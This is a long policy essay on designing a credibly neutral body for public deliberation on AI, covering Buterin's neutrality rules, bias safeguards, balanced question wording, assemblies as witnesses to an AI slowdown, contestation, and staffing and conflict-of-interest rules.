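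The idea of credible neutrality comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. *Credible Neutrality* (Buterin, 2020) is about mechanisms, such as auctions, elections and private property, that use information from many people to make a decision those people care about. Buterin calls a mechanism credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design alone that it doesn't discriminate for or against specific people. A rule that hides any post flagged by five users meets this standard, but one that hides any post the moderators consider prejudiced against blue-eyed people does not, even though most people would approve of its aim.

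For a mechanism to be credibly neutral, each participant has to see that it is fair and that everyone else sees this too. Otherwise, they may expect the others to abandon it. Game theorists call this shared awareness common knowledge. Buterin wants the fairness to be plain enough that an observer with little education would recognise it despite hostile propaganda.

He gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

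1. Don't write specific people or outcomes into it. Most of the information in the result should come from the participants, not the designer.
2. Publish the rules and let anyone verify that the organisers follow them. People's individual inputs can stay secret, as votes do.
3. Keep it simple. With fifty interacting settings, a designer can probably find a combination that produces any result, but with one or two this is much harder.
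4. Don't change it often. A designer who can't foresee who will benefit years from now has little chance to favour friends, and every revision gives a new chance.

Buterin doesn't claim that any mechanism is fully neutral. Ethereum's payments to the people who ran its computers, for example, favoured those with cheap electricity. He also warns against acting only when complete neutrality is possible, because some problems would then never get solved. In the short term he would accept an imperfect mechanism, if necessary with built-in limits such as an expiry date.

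### From software to an organisation

Buterin considers a 20-year patent for any invention credibly neutral, but not a government committee that hands out $1 billion for curing cancer. This should worry the founders of an intermediate body, because an organisation that picks questions, invites experts and writes reports has more in common with the committee.

The rule against naming people or outcomes works well for recruitment, since nobody has to name participants chosen by lottery. Under the same rule, the commissioner shouldn't reveal what it hopes to hear. Tang describes the minister's commitment to the public in Taiwan's exercise on fraudulent advertisements as "I really don't know what is proportionate". That is more neutral than presenting a draft bill, although the minister still assumed that the government should act. Every body has to name expert witnesses, so it can only publish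 the rule for choosing them, for instance that each side fills the same number of places.

Verification is harder for an organisation than for software. Anyone with a copy of a program can rerun it and should get the same result, but nobody can rerun a weekend of conversation. The body can make a few steps, such as the lottery and the final vote count, almost as easy to check as software. It could also record the small-group discussions, but participants would speak less freely. Letting each side send observers who promise to keep names secret is a reasonable compromise.

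Buterin's advice to change rules rarely applies here with little adaptation. The body should have one standing protocol for all topics and revise it at set intervals, with each revision applying only to exercises commissioned after it. A new body will make mistakes and want to correct them immediately. Unless a mistake makes the current exercise worthless, the body would do better to publish the mistake and wait until the next scheduled revision to correct it.

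Simplicity conflicts with good deliberation. An assembly has dozens of settings, including quotas for age and region, the order of speakers, the size of the tables and the share of votes a recommendation needs. By Buterin's reasoning, an organiser could use these to steer the assembly to almost any conclusion. Yet removing them would be worse, because without quotas or trained facilitators the loudest people have the most influence. Jury trials have complicated rules of evidence, but most people understand that a lottery picks the jurors and that both sides call witnesses. The body could likewise make its most important choices easy to explain and leave the other settings at defaults that don't vary with the topic. Critics could then concentrate on any default that had changed.

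The biggest difference between Ethereum's software and an organisation is that an organisation has staff. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin on Why Ethereum Must Stay Neutral* reports Buterin's view that people can support Ethereum while disagreeing with him about AI or cuisine. The software runs the same way whatever its founder believes, but a director's opinions can affect an organisation's work even without a financial conflict of interest. DemocracyNext, which organises assemblies, suggests in *AI governance* that deliberation is "perhaps an intentional way to slow things down just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and safe. Many people would find that sensible, but a company that sees delay as the main danger would have grounds to ask for a different operator, or at least a second one.

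### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter an exercise at seven points. The safeguards below all leave something for an outsider to inspect.

| Point | How it could favour one side | Safeguard | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The commissioner leaves out an option it fears | A protocol published before recruitment, listing the options it rejected | Whether the report answers the published question |
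| Wording | The question contains one side's argument | A wording panel with opposed sides | All the drafts and each side's comments |
| Recruitment | One side's supporters accept the invitation more often | A public lottery, and a survey of participants before the briefing | Their starting opinions against those of a separate random sample |
| Expert witnesses | Organisers invite people they know | An evidence panel on which each side names its own witnesses | Who nominated whom, speaking times and the full briefing |
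| Facilitation | Facilitators encourage some arguments and cut others short | A fixed script, with facilitators assigned to tables at random | Whether results differ by facilitator |
| Summary | The report omits minority views or leaves out the numbers | Open data with names removed, and vote counts for every recommendation | Whether another analyst reaches the same findings |
| Timing of release | The commissioner holds back an unwelcome result until after the decision | A publication date set at the start | Whether the report came out that day, to everyone at once |

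Recruitment has to withstand organised attempts to influence it. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised readers who got into a planned worldwide assembly to coordinate with experts and point out errors "on the pro-safety side". That is legitimate campaigning, and an AI company could give its employees similar advice. A lottery makes such advice nearly harmless because it would pick very few of the readers. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite Yu-Shan Tseng's research on the participation platforms Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, where well-connected citizens exploited the rules and mobilised their networks. They see the problem as hidden coordination rather than coordination itself. The body could therefore ask participants whether any group had briefed them, and publish the totals.

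The evidence participants are given can bias an exercise even if recruitment is fair. Under the scheme for a citizens' council that would select AI constitutions, members would first be briefed for three months. According to Tech Policy Press, AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and a US government centre would probably vet them. Some of the constitutions the council could choose from would come from the AI companies. By the end of the briefing, members might sincerely accept the industry's assumptions as basic facts.

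Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a better model. Around 20 randomly chosen voters examine a ballot measure and question the campaigns for and against it. But disputes about AI often have more than two sides. Someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears biased hiring software may both want regulation but agree on little else. The body could hear witnesses for each position that has organised support, and let any group left out publish its objection alongside the evidence.

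Taiwan used software for part of the facilitation, which Tang compares to using a chess clock. The software showed transcripts, reminded quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Software can apply the same rules at every table, and outsiders can inspect it if the organisers publish the code. But this software also summarised the discussions, and AI summaries can be biased.

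Official statistics offer a precedent for controlling the timing of release. In 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures, after statisticians had complained for years that the practice damaged trust. A regulator that reasonably wants time to prepare its reply to a report can take that time after publication.

A rerun by a second operator tests several of these points at once, because the second operator uses its own recruits and facilitators. Small differences between the two results mean little. If the population is evenly split and each operator draws a random group of 100, the results will be within about 14 percentage points of each other 19 times out of 20. With groups of 500, the figure is about 6 points. Discussion widens the range, since people at the same table influence each other. A rerun can therefore expose a badly rigged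 exercise but not a slight tilt. It also repeats any slant in the question, because both operators ask it in the same words. A rerun roughly doubles the cost, but the body could pick a few exercises at random for one, so that no operator knows in advance whose work will be rerun.

### Two ways to ask about slowing AI down

Suppose the body wants to know whether people would support slowing AI development. A group worried about the risks proposes this question:

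> Should governments slow down AI development so that safety research can catch up?

An industry association proposes another:

> Should governments hold back AI development, even if this delays new medicines and lets rival countries take the lead?

Each question includes its writers' best argument but not their opponents'. Much smaller changes in wording can also shift answers substantially. In a 1940 experiment by Donald Rugg, 54% of people with an opinion would "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% would "not allow" them.

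Neither question specifies a kind of AI. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) compares AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. Tang thinks that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to those uses instead. Someone who agreed with all of this could honestly answer yes or no to either question.

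The body could give the wording to a panel of six people, three from each camp, with a survey specialist in the chair who has no vote. Each side would begin by marking every phrase in the other's draft that it considers loaded. They would probably strike out "hold back" and the closing clause of each question, and move the arguments in those clauses to the briefing, at equal length. They would then have to decide which systems they mean, who would do the slowing and for how long. The result might be:

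> Some companies are training AI systems more capable than any now in use. For the next two years, should your government require them to go more slowly, leave the pace to them, or help them go faster?

Half the participants would see the options in reverse order. Participants would then answer a follow-up question about whether their choice depends on what other countries do, because the industry's point about rivals matters to many people.

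The panel would probably still argue about whether to include the option "help them go faster". The industry side would say that leaving companies alone looks extreme without it, and the other side would reply that including it makes leaving them alone look like the sensible middle. Both would be right, and no survey specialist could settle the matter. Neither side should have a veto, because a side that expected to lose could then stall indefinitely. If the panel can't agree by a fixed date, the body should give each side's version to a random half of the participants and publish both results. If 60% want a slowdown under one version and 40% under the other, recipients learn that many people haven't made up their minds.

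Finally, the panel should try the question on a couple of dozen members of the public and ask them what they think it means. Britain's Electoral Commission did similar testing before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership. The government had proposed a yes-or-no question on whether the country should remain a member. The Commission found that people thought this wording favoured staying, and recommended that the question mention both remaining and leaving. The government accepted, although the change probably hurt the side it later campaigned for.

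### An assembly as witness to a slowdown

The most ambitious use for a credibly neutral body would be to help rivals slow down together. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) put forward an earlier version of the idea of a global assembly on AI. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a more specific role for it.

Landemore and Tang see a race among AI companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang point out that the race continues anyway, because Washington and Beijing each fear that holding back would give the other an advantage.

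Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

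An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a government thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it can expect 4p from slowing down and 3 from racing. It should slow down if p is above 75%, so better information about the rival could change its decision. Now suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, because the lead would be decisive. The expected value of racing is then 3 + 2p, which is more than 4p for any probability p, so reassurance about the rival would not change the government's decision.

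According to Landemore and Tang, the players in a stag hunt need verification and a witness they all believe. The promised outside evaluators could provide some of the verification, but they couldn't reassure a rival government while the companies hire them. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

What the assembly would witness is less clear. Its members couldn't detect a hidden data center, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* gives good reasons for leaving technical diagnosis to specialists. But members could set the risk thresholds that companies now set themselves. They could also check whether evaluators received the promised access and published what they found, much as ordinary citizens observe vote counts. Both tasks would make existing verification easier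 to believe, but they couldn't make up for a lack of it.

### Whether rival governments would accept it

Washington and Beijing probably wouldn't accept a neutral witness today. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down", though they have plenty to talk about. An assembly might help if each country is unwilling to slow down because it distrusts the other. But if either thinks it can win, they are no longer in a stag hunt, where both sides do best by cooperating and each needs only to trust that the other will.

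Diplomacy in 2026 gives little encouragement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart over a series of summits, including the UN's Global Dialogue. China opened its own World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July, and representatives of dozens of countries attended a high-level meeting there on global AI governance, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, and Gardels (2026), in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, sees the meeting as reflecting a world of spheres of influence. Leaders who prefer to settle matters among themselves have little reason to want a citizens' group that is independent of them all.

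Membership would cause trouble too. A lottery in proportion to population would give China about 17 of 100 seats and the United States about 4, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Giving the two countries equal numbers would break Buterin's first rule and weaken the claim to represent humanity. Operators would also need Beijing's permission to recruit in China, and Americans might doubt that Chinese members could speak freely, since a secret ballot hides how people vote but not what they say in discussion. Beijing could point out that many of the organisations promoting such assemblies are Western. Because fairness has to be common knowledge, each government would have to trust the assembly and believe that the other did too.

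Supporters are more optimistic. A call for public participation published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, says that such participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". It is hard to name an assembly that has done this between rival powers. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, place their hopes in the permanent global assembly that began with climate policy. Its early backers included Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. Their support is useful, but none of the three is a leading developer of AI, so they have little AI development to slow down.

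In August 2026 Landemore thought a global assembly meeting in person would be the right approach if there were more time. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes her faster alternative, which is to question people through the AI companies' own models, since no government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people. But this would make the companies part of the body that is supposed to be independent of them. The services she lists, including ChatGPT and Gemini, are also American and not officially available in China.

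*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), published a few days before the essay with Landemore, puts more weight on rules than on assurance. Tang wrote that under voluntary commitments alone, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Those restrictions gave even distrustful governments a reason to sign. A slowdown in AI would probably need similar penalties, which an assembly can't impose. An assembly could more plausibly start as a witness between companies in one country, or between governments on fairly good terms, and build a record that rivals could examine later.

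### The case for contestation

Some critics think a carefully neutral procedure can do harm by making a political dispute look settled. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public interest has no fixed content, so people need ways to challenge any account of it, even one that a fair process produced. They write mainly about AI companies, but their argument applies equally to an intermediate body.

Some critics say, correctly, that no framing is neutral. Even the balanced question about the pace of AI makes speed the issue, when some people would rather discuss who owns the systems. A wording panel can balance the camps it knows about, but not a view that nobody has organised around yet. No safeguard fully solves this, but some procedures are still much more neutral than others, as Buterin says of mechanisms. Critics can attack a question more easily if the body has published its drafts and the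 objections to them. The body could also give participants time at the start to say that the question is the wrong one, and its report should state how many did.

Another criticism is that consensus procedures can silence opposition. Cohen and Suzor draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that reaching a consensus can involve excluding someone. In Taiwan, each table of ten had to find something everyone could live with, and Tang acknowledges that the most drastic proposals therefore never got beyond the table. In the final vote, Tang reports, more than 85% were happy with the package and the rest could live with it. This near-unanimous vote came after the rule had removed the proposals most likely to divide people. Removing them probably did little harm in the case of fraudulent advertisements, which hardly anyone defends. But suppose 10% of the population wants a complete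 ban on training more capable AI. Each table would have about one such person, the other nine could block the proposal, and the final report might not mention a ban.

The body can avoid this by not requiring consensus. Participants in a deliberative poll answer a confidential questionnaire and never have to agree. Oregon's voters publish the strongest arguments on both sides of a measure along with their findings. Cohen and Suzor suggest that members of standards bodies should be able to publish dissenting opinions. An assembly could do the same by giving any position with at least 10% support a page in the report, written by the people who hold it.

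Cohen and Suzor set three requirements for effective public contestation, and a body of this kind could help to meet each of them.

People first need to be able to organise, because groups can pool money and knowledge and keep up pressure for years, whereas participants chosen by lottery arrive as individuals and go home afterwards. Cohen and Suzor accept that a body may need criteria to keep out bad-faith groups, but don't want participation to be purely by invitation. An intermediate body could let any group that meets published criteria propose witnesses or challenge a report.

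They also want a separation of powers, with several partly independent actors who check one another. Formal power isn't enough, as OpenAI's nonprofit board found in 2023. It used its authority to dismiss Altman but didn't explain its reasons persuasively, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back. Advisers without any formal power are weaker still. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for drones armed with tasers. An intermediate body could divide its work among several organisations, as Sciencewise does, and make it hard for any of them to dismiss the others.

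The last requirement is information from independent sources. If only AI companies can describe what their systems do, an assembly and its critics both depend on those companies. Cohen and Suzor recommend published audits, incident reports from the public and access rights for researchers. These would also give an assembly better evidence.

Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, a whistle-blower, press coverage, lawsuits and official inquiries together exposed the errors and illegality of Australia's Robodebt scheme. This contestation did not require the public to reach a balanced view. *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further and argues that research on AI and democracy should focus on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour, rather than on sortition and deliberation. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* dismisses OpenAI's plans for a representative "democratic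 process" as "too anodyne".

The main weakness of contestation is that it favours people who are already organised. Cohen and Suzor themselves note that technology companies pay more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue. AI companies can afford to contest decisions for years, but someone denied benefits by an algorithm usually can't. An assembly brings in people who would never join a campaign. Cohen and Suzor therefore want contestation alongside deliberation.

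An intermediate body could accept formal objections to its procedure for 30 days after each report. An outside reviewer whom the body can't dismiss would rule on them, and the body would attach the objections and rulings to the report. Opponents might use objections to cause delay, so during the review the report should stay public and the recipient's deadline for replying should keep running.

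## Appointing and managing staff

An outside reviewer can rule on objections only after an exercise ends. Until then, the people running it make dozens of small decisions that no published protocol covers. For each job, the founders need to know what the person doing it could distort, and whether to employ someone permanently, hire for each exercise or use an outsider.

### Nine jobs and what they can distort

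| Job | What it can distort | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Which requests the body accepts, and who becomes director | Outside the staff, on fixed terms |
| Director | Hiring, priorities and resistance to pressure | Permanent post, one fixed term per person |
| Process designers | Format, timetable and voting rules | Permanent |
| Recruiters | Who gets an invitation, and who gets a second call | Permanent |
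| Facilitators | Who speaks, and which ideas a table drops | Hired per exercise |
| Evidence editors | What participants take to be established fact | Permanent, advised by outside experts on each topic |
| AI specialists | What participants think is technically possible | Permanent, with company insiders only as witnesses |
| Data analysts | Which differences count as findings | Permanent |
| Outside evaluator | Whether a badly run exercise passes as a good one | Outside the body |

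Recruitment looks like a routine task to contract out, but Ireland's experience suggests otherwise. In 2018 its citizens' assembly dropped seven replacement members after learning that an employee of the polling company had found them through personal contacts. Irish civil servants later brought the lottery in-house and made it more robust, according to Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*

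An assembly needs many facilitators for only a few weekends, so the body can hire them for each exercise instead of employing them permanently. This also stops them from learning what the director likes to hear, but it gives them a reason to please whoever awards the next contract. The body could reduce this problem by training a pool of facilitators and choosing from it by lottery. A country with few facilitators can build such a pool. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day course in Vilnius for 30 practitioners from Lithuania and the wider Baltic region. The lead facilitator of the Vilnius assembly took the course and is now running two more assemblies in other Lithuanian municipalities.

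The evaluator should start work before anyone designs the exercise, as DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends. The director shouldn't choose the evaluator or control the fee. A parliamentary committee or a research council could do both instead.

### Choosing the board

Having the government appoint the board is quick and makes ministers more likely to listen. In Ireland, for example, the prime minister (Taoiseach) nominates the chair of each citizens' assembly. Saintraint thinks this helps secure political support from the start but may keep out more radical perspectives. Government appointment would be a poor choice for an AI body if the same government were trying to attract AI companies.

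A cross-party vote gives the opposition a say, but it can also lead to deadlock. Each house of Germany's parliament elects half the judges of the Constitutional Court by a two-thirds majority, so candidates usually have to be acceptable to both left and right. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three judges because conservative members objected to one of the candidates. It filled the seats only in September, after that candidate had withdrawn.

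Another method is to let opposed interests nominate equal numbers of members. Acas, which settles workplace disputes in Britain, comes close to this, because the minister who appoints its council must consult employers' organisations about some of the seats and trade unions about an equal number. Disputes about AI don't have two well-organised sides. The nearest example is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016. The Partnership's *Our Team* lists board members employed by Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI alongside people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities. But seats alone may not give critics much influence. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned its membership in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes.

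A looser version is to pick individuals known for opposing views, without asking any organisation to nominate them. In *How to Create a Citizen Assembly*, Barker cites Canada's assemblies on electoral reform, whose overseeing committee included academics and public figures who disagreed with each other.

East Belgium chooses the 24 members of its permanent citizens' council by lottery from former assembly participants, and they serve for 18 months. These members know what a badly run session is like and don't owe their seats to anyone. But they may know little about supervising accounts or dismissing a director, and people who disliked their assembly are less likely to volunteer.

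A mixture of appointment methods would probably work best. On a board of nine, a parliamentary committee could elect the chair by a two-thirds majority, AI companies could nominate two members, consumer, labour and civil liberties groups could nominate two, and a lottery among former participants could fill the other four seats. No group would then have a majority. If the committee couldn't agree on a chair within 90 days, a lottery among its shortlisted candidates would choose one. A new body has no former participants, so at first it would have to fill those four seats with people who had taken part in assemblies on other subjects.

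The director should attend board meetings without a vote, because the board has to judge the director's work. Small organisations often don't keep these roles separate. For example, DemocracyNext's *Foundation Details* lists five board directors, two of whom are its own executives.

### Ireland's seconded civil servants

Ireland has held a Constitutional Convention and five citizens' assemblies, covering 18 topics in total. Once an assembly has its terms of reference, it operates independently of the government and parliament, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *About Citizens' Assemblies*. But civil servants on loan from their departments do most of the administration, under a secretary whom the Taoiseach appoints. The Taoiseach told parliament that his department provides administrative support (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3*, 2025).

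The chair has a lot of discretion. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, a science communicator and broadcaster, describes chairing the assembly on biodiversity loss in 2022 and 2023. Apart from the terms of reference, no formal document set out her functions. She oversaw the programme, had to make sure that experts and moderators were impartial, and would have had the casting vote in a tie. At first she refused the job because she felt unqualified. She later did it alongside her university post, and thinks she should have asked for a lighter workload.

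An expert advisory group supports the chair and secretariat. Among other duties, it advises on the criteria for choosing speakers and recommends names, according to the Citizens' Assembly. The members change with the topic. For abortion, they were doctors, lawyers and ethicists. Six people advised on climate change, one of whom wrote about it for ICARUS (2018), the blog of a climate research centre at Maynooth University. The assembly on drugs had a general advisory group, a legal one, and one that included people with experience of drug use, according to slides by its chair, Reid (2023). Three people sat on both the general and lived-experience groups, and the political scientist John Garry advised on both climate and drugs. Using the same advisers repeatedly preserves knowledge of how assemblies work but concentrates influence among a few people.

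The secretariat hired an outside agency, Quality Matters, to provide table facilitators and note-takers for the biodiversity assembly. Six members usually form a steering group that speaks to the chair on behalf of the rest. Members can bring about changes by pressing for them. For example, the biodiversity assembly held a session on the rights of nature only because members asked for one.

Saintraint points out that this model fits poorly with the OECD's advice that a team at arm's length from the commissioner should run the process. Civil servants she and Jane Suiter interviewed replied that the public already trusts them to run core institutions. They also had practical reasons, since Ireland had no deliberation practitioners of its own and hiring British contractors would have been politically sensitive. The officials also have a good record, having negotiated payment for members and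 opened the lottery to non-citizen residents, except on constitutional questions.

Their defence is less convincing for AI. An official on loan from an industry ministry that is courting AI companies may not want to produce a report that embarrasses the minister, because they will eventually return to that ministry. An AI body could borrow staff from only those departments without a stake in the topic, and have the civil service's central personnel office decide their next posts. Seconded staff also leave when the work stops. The current Irish government has chosen not to convene an assembly, and Saintraint warns that knowledge could be lost as experienced staff move to other jobs.

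### How newDemocracy separates the roles

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian research organisation, works with governments to design and oversee citizens' juries, which are small citizens' assemblies. It shares the operator's work with professional facilitators, so that neither the government nor the people it pays to run the meetings control the whole exercise.

newDemocracy's *UNDEF Handbook* (2018), written for the UN Democracy Fund, recommends that large public decisions have separate oversight, for example by a university, a judge or an independent organisation. According to the handbook, people may suspect facilitators of delivering the result the client wants, because they are contractors with a task to complete. It says this suspicion is generally wrong but still damages trust.

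The newDemocracy Foundation runs the jury lottery itself and gives governments no information about jurors, according to its *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* It doesn't bid for contracts. According to *How We Work*, firms competing for a government project may include the foundation in their bids, and it offers all of them the same published terms. The foundation's only contract is with the government, so the winning firm can't remove the foundation to silence a complaint.

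During the meetings, government staff observe and speak only when participants want to hear from them. The handbook calls this keeping advice "on-tap but not on-top". The participants write the final report themselves, starting from a blank page, and nobody edits it. In Ireland, by contrast, the chair and secretariat draft recommendations from summaries of the discussions, which members then revise and vote on. The Irish approach probably produces clearer recommendations, but it lets the chair and secretariat decide what members debate. An AI body could let participants write the recommendations, with a lawyer adding comments that the participants are free to ignore.

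The handbook also notes that readers tend to be wary of a government briefing because they know who wrote it, but may not question one from an independent institution. An AI body should therefore name the editors of each briefing and list their interests at the front.

This separation still leaves the government as the client, since it signs the contract and agrees the question. The foundation also wants more citizens' juries, which gives it a reason to judge them leniently, so it isn't a substitute for an outside evaluator. DemocracyNext separates the roles differently, by advising on design and leaving facilitation to local organisations. In Oregon it helped with an assembly run by Healthy Democracy, a practitioner organisation. A new local nonprofit that grew out of that assembly plans to start another in December 2026, on the impacts of AI.

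### Experts with ties to AI companies

Experts without ties to industry are harder to find for frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, than for housing, where plenty of experts have never worked for a developer. Most people who know frontier systems from the inside work for the companies that build them, take money from those companies or hope to join them.

#### Two existing teams

The organisations working on public input into AI are small, and several of their people have close ties to AI companies. On its website, the Collective Intelligence Project lists seven people in operating roles, plus fellows, advisers and two board directors. The interim president of its board works on language models at Google. Its executive director previously worked at Microsoft, and its lead product manager at Meta. Audrey Tang, who wants a citizens' assembly to act as a witness to an AI slowdown, is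 a senior research fellow.

The project's co-founder Saffron Huang is a research scientist at Anthropic and an adviser to the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Saffron Huang*. The project's website still lists her as board secretary, so one of the two pages is probably out of date. Either role matters to outsiders because the project ran its best-known exercise with Anthropic in 2023.

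The Collective Intelligence Project works with AI labs but says it relies entirely on philanthropic donations and currently takes no money from commercial partnerships. This rule is useful, but it applies to the organisation's income and doesn't cover the salaries and shares of the people who govern it.

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *About* page lists 11 team members and a board of four, including the chief executive, Aviv Ovadya. The team has supported pilots at several frontier AI companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Aviv Ovadya* page lists Meta and OpenAI among them, and gives newDemocracy as another of his affiliations. If a new body asked either the Foundation or newDemocracy to run an exercise and the other to evaluate it, the reviewers could be colleagues of the people under review.

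None of this shows that either organisation has slanted its work. Their contacts probably helped persuade companies to try public input at all. But a critic of AI companies can't tell from outside whether the contacts influenced the findings, and a national body would need stricter rules.

#### What stricter rules would cost

In an invented example, a country has 40 people who could explain to an assembly how companies train and test frontier systems. Of these, 20 work for AI companies, 8 left one within the past two years, 6 depend on company grants or free computing power, and 6 have no such ties. If the rules only require disclosure, almost all 40 remain eligible. Excluding current employees leaves 20, adding a two-year cooling-off period leaves 12, and also banning company funding leaves 6.

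Disclosure is therefore the rule that loses the least expertise, and everyone should have to follow it. The form should cover shares, grants, job applications and close family as well as employers. According to Fortune (2025), Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He later joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. Before he took that job, a form that asked only about his employer would have missed his most important connection, which was his marriage.

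Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. So the body needs rules beyond disclosure for anyone who edits evidence or helps write a question.

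Recusal means that people step aside when a topic affects a company they have ties to. It works for a question about one company's chatbot, as long as the rule also covers people with ties to its competitors. It doesn't work for a topic like the pace of AI development, because every specialist with ties to any AI company would have to step aside.

A cooling-off period between leaving an AI company and joining the body excludes the people whose knowledge is most recent. AI changes so fast that someone who left a company two years ago may never have used the kind of system under discussion. Six to twelve months is a reasonable compromise for permanent staff. The body also needs a waiting period before departing staff can join an AI company, since those who hope to work for one have a reason to favour it while still at the body. This will deter young researchers, who may not want to rule out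 the best-paid jobs in their field, unless the body pays them while they wait.

Pairing experts with opposed views lets the body use people with ties instead of excluding them. For each briefing, a specialist sympathetic to the companies and one critical of them would write a list of statements they both accept and a list of statements they dispute, with each side's reasons. Participants would read both lists. This takes about twice as much expert time and can make a fringe opinion look as respectable as a common one. The evidence editors should therefore say roughly how many specialists hold each view, where surveys exist.

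Companies may offer to lend engineers for free. This gives the body up-to-date knowledge that it couldn't otherwise afford, but the engineer's next promotion depends on the company. A sensible policy would limit loans to three months, have the body pay the engineer's salary, and bar the engineer from seeing draft questions, participants' details or unpublished results. Companies would probably lend fewer people on these terms. Alternatively, the body could treat company engineers as newDemocracy treats government staff, and have them answer participants' questions in public and then leave.

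The body's permanent AI specialists have to explain systems accurately and notice when a witness is evasive. A good academic or technical journalist can do this, so the body needs less inside knowledge than it might seem to. For the question about the children's chatbot, someone who understands data protection would be more useful than someone who has trained a frontier model.

### A staffing plan for a national body

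This plan is for a body that runs two citizens' assemblies and four online exercises a year. Each assembly has 100 members who meet for four weekends, as in the Stotles notice for Ireland's biodiversity assembly, *Provision of services relating to the facilitation and note taking*. Each assembly takes about six months from start to finish, newDemocracy's usual estimate. In each online exercise, about 1,000 people propose statements and vote on them over three weeks. A full-time employee works 220 days a year.

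The workloads below are assumptions that a new body should replace with its own records after the first year. They include a lot of preparation, which is realistic. *How to guides*, from the British participation charity Involve, prices preparation and design for an assembly at £15,000 to £25,000, compared with £20,000 to £30,000 for the meetings.

| Permanent specialists | Days per assembly | Days per online exercise | Days a year | Staff |
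|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process designers | 120 | 40 | 400 | 2 |
| Recruiters, who also support participants | 130 | 40 | 420 | 2 |
| Evidence editors | 140 | 35 | 420 | 2 |
| AI specialists | 110 | 40 | 380 | 2 |
| Data analysts | 40 | 60 | 320 | 2 |
| Total | 540 | 215 | 1,940 | 10 |

Ten people provide 2,200 days, so about 12% of their time is left for illness, training and the occasional rerun of an exercise. The body also needs a director, a finance and contracts manager, a communications officer, and someone to keep the records and the register of interests, which brings the permanent staff to 14. Irish parliamentary committees have three or four staff each, according to eolas Magazine's *Committee Secretariat*, so the body would have about as many staff as four committees.

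| Hired for each exercise | People | Days each | Exercises a year | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly chair | 1 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Lead facilitators | 2 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| Table facilitators | 15 | 10 | 2 | 300 |
| Note-takers | 15 | 10 | 2 | 300 |
| Online moderators | 4 | 15 | 4 | 240 |
| Total | | | | 1,000 |

The temporary staff add up to about four and a half full-time jobs. The ten days for facilitators and note-takers are eight days of meetings and two of training. The nine board members, an advisory group of about six experts for each topic, and an evaluator are outside the body. The evaluator spends 60 days on each assembly and 15 on each online exercise, or 180 days a year.

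The number of facilitators is the easiest figure to dispute. The plan seats at most seven members at each table, as some practitioners recommend. The newDemocracy handbook suggests one or two facilitators for every 35 to 40 people, which would mean between three and six for the whole assembly. Using six and no note-takers would save more than 500 days a year. But six facilitators could not watch every table at once, and confident speakers might dominate the unwatched ones.

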